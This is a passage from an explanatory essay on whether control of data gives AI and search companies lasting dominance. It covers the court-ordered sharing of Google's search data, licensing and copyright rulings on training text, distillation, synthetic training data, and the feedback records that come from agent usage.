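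This complicates both sides of the argument about data. If Google's records would improve Bing's results so little, data is probably not the main reason Google dominates search on desktop computers. But Google has still kept about 90 per cent of the market, and diminishing returns to data can't erode a dominant position that rests largely on habit and defaults.

The result may not hold on phones, where Bing had 1.3 per cent of searches and Google 94.9 per cent. Allcott and colleagues also call their estimates of data sharing speculative, and they model how sharing would affect an established competitor, not a new one.

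### What the court ordered

In September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some of its data with "qualified competitors". These companies would receive certain information from Google's index of web pages once, and the click data behind two of its ranking systems at least twice. Google doesn't have to hand over the ranking systems themselves, its advertising data or its Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. The judgment lasts six years.

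Mehta reasoned that Google's exclusive agreements had given it data that its competitors could not match, so sharing the data would take away part of what it had gained illegally. The Cliqz experiment suggests that competitors would benefit most on rare queries. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, testified that access to Google's click data would probably save his company years of work.

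Mehta knew of an earlier version of the study by Allcott and colleagues. He accepted that sharing might do little for Bing on desktop computers but thought it might help more on phones.

Google objected that competitors would rely on its work instead of improving their own products, and that it would have less reason to innovate if it had to give away the results. In response, Mehta limited how often Google must share its data, but he also thought competition from AI companies would force Google to keep investing. Google also worried that a competitor could use the click data to train a language model to imitate its rankings, though its expert conceded he was not claiming that such a competitor would match Google's quality.

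In his ruling, Mehta described chatbots as a possible threat to Google's dominance, which gave him a reason not to ban Google's payments for default placement. But chatbots also depend on search. Many look up web pages before they answer, a method called grounding, and a poor search engine will give them poor pages. AI companies can therefore request Google's search data too. Under the final judgment of December 2025, a qualified competitor may use the data to compete with Google in search or AI, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

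Mehta refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its Gemini models. Google had considered using click data in the first and largest stage of Gemini's training, but decided the benefits didn't justify doing so. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't use such data at that stage either. Google did use some "search data" later, to train a model that writes the AI summaries above its search results, but the government didn't show how much this helped. Mehta found that the Gemini app had no clear advantage over other chatbots in accuracy.

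This is good evidence that dominance in search records does not automatically become dominance in AI models. It is weaker evidence about AI products that people use like a search engine, because those products generate their own click records. Mehta also banned exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app, and he seems to have done so partly because Google's dominance in search could carry over to such products.

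The trial also gave an example of a better algorithm replacing data. Google trained a ranking system called RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier systems and got better results. If competitors can make similar advances, they may need fewer records than Google once did. So far, though, language models have reduced the need for click data without eliminating it.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing during the appeal. According to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, Google argued that it would have to "irreversibly disclose" valuable data. The argument has some force, because a court can't make a competitor's engineers forget what they learned from a dataset.

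In May Mehta rejected the request as premature. Nobody had yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. The sharing was still months away, more than five and a half years after the government sued in October 2020.

In July the government asked the appeals court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* says the two sides jointly asked to argue the case as early as 9 December.

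The order will probably help small search engines and AI companies that are building their own search tools. It is unlikely to reduce Google's share much by itself, because Google can still pay to be the default search engine.

### Who gets paid for text?

Language models learn mainly from text such as books, news articles and forum posts, which people wrote for other reasons. Thousands of publishers and millions of individuals own this text, so no single company could buy it all.

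Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that the low price of information helps the largest AI companies. Since copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero. The people who produce it earn little, while companies with the computing power to process huge amounts of it capture most of the value. Vincent and colleagues see no natural limit to the concentration that could follow, and want writers, researchers and others to bargain as groups over how AI companies use their work.

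Their explanation of why writers have so little bargaining power is convincing, but cheap copying helps small AI companies as well as large ones. Collective bargaining could favour the largest labs. If a group of publishers charged every developer $500 million a year, a lab with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion would spend less than 2 per cent of that revenue on the licence, while most start-ups couldn't afford it. The group could avoid this by charging small developers less.

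Some owners of text have already sold licences. News reports in 2024 put Google's licence for posts on the forum site Reddit at about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with the newspaper owner News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. Reddit also sold a licence to OpenAI within months of its deal with Google.

Exclusive licences are expensive because the seller gives up its other customers. Suppose three labs would each pay a publisher $30 million a year for its archive. A lab that wanted the archive to itself would have to pay at least $90 million a year. The extra $60 million is worth paying only if keeping the archive from two competitors adds that much to the lab's profit, which is unlikely if those competitors can get similar text from another publisher.

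Website owners can also try to keep AI companies out. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Crawlers are programs that visit web pages and copy them.

Blocks on scraping are hard to enforce. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI company Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, alleging that they had taken its posts from Google's search results. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google could crawl, and that Perplexity showed its contents within hours.

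Google has an advantage in crawling the web because a publisher that blocks its search crawler disappears from the Google results that bring in readers. Mehta found some evidence that Google could crawl more of the web than its competitors could, but a Google executive testified that few publishers block only its competitors. Mehta also declined to give publishers more choice over how Google uses their content, because this had nothing to do with the agreements he had ruled illegal.

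### The price of a book

In 2025 American judges began to decide whether AI training is fair use, the copying that copyright law allows without permission. In June Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He also found it fair use to scan the millions of printed books Anthropic had bought, many of them second-hand. But he did not consider it fair use to download more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

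If other courts follow Alsup, a lab can legally train on a book for the price of one second-hand copy and the cost of scanning it. Neither the author nor a competitor with an exclusive licence could prevent this. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was for piracy, and the company could afford it, since it equalled about 18 days' revenue at the rate reached by March 2026. A small company that did the same would probably have gone bankrupt.

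Other judges have been less favourable to AI companies. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that Meta's model would hurt sales of their books. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases. In February 2025 another judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing search tool.

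The Ross case matters most for dominance because Ross wanted the data to compete with its owner. A company that copies a dominant firm's database often wants to replace that firm, while a lab that trains on novels is not usually trying to replace the novelist's publisher. If courts treat copying by would-be competitors more strictly, copyright will protect a dominant holder of data better than it protects most authors.

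### Ways round an owner

A lab that can't get a particular text can often do without it, for example by using only text that nobody can withhold. In June 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two small models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. Open text was therefore enough to build a decent model, though these models were well behind the best ones of the time.

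A model can also produce its own training data if a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model on maths problems without any worked solutions from people, by letting it try many solutions and rewarding the correct ones. The model's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. This method works well for maths and programming but is harder to use for a legal memo or a sales plan, because no program can reliably check whether the result is good.

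Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek tried both methods on the same mid-sized model, which scored 47 per cent on the maths competition after training on its own attempts and 73 per cent after training on examples generated mostly by DeepSeek's best model. Distillation can therefore give a small developer much of what a large lab spent heavily to achieve, which may help to explain why open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

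OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but this is hard to enforce. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in making its competitors' progress look like theft, but the scale is plausible. The surest defence is to keep a model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that competitors can't collect its answers, but the lab then gives up the revenue from selling access.

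Labs also pay people to write and grade examples. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the largest companies that organise this work. OpenAI then wound down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to leave too. If Meta hoped to control the supply of human training data, the purchase had the opposite effect, because it drove customers to competitors that were ready to hire the same kinds of experts.

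### Records of people at work

All these methods work less well for data that exists only because people use a particular product. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, rejects its first attempt and accepts the second, the agent's developer gets feedback that no public website contains. A competitor could pay programmers to do similar tasks, but it would struggle to reproduce millions of real projects, including the odd requests that nobody would think to invent.

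Such records can be useful quickly. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described training its code-suggestion model on whether users accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. But Cursor changed the training method as well as the data, so the figures don't show how well a competitor with half as many users would have done.

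The largest labs can't train on everything their customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and some of the most valuable work happens inside businesses. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, which suggests it valued the records enough to accept some complaints about privacy.

Gains from agent records probably diminish as they do in search, with common tasks levelling off first and rare ones continuing to improve. But the same gain in quality could matter more to an agent's customers than to people using a search engine. Suppose each doubling of a lab's records cuts its agent's failures by a tenth. If a competitor's agent fails on 10 per cent of tasks, the agent of a lab with 16 times as many records (four doublings) fails on about 6.6 per cent. Someone searching for a restaurant might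 not notice a difference of that size, but a company that pays staff to repair every failure would notice it and might switch to the better agent.

The loop has not yet locked in a leader. OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023, and presumably the most records of how people used a chatbot, but by 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it in selling businesses access to models. Competitors could still attract customers with a better model and then collect their own records. That would become harder if one company's agent came preinstalled on most phones and office computers, as Google's search engine did, because competitors would have fewer chances to show customers that theirs were better.
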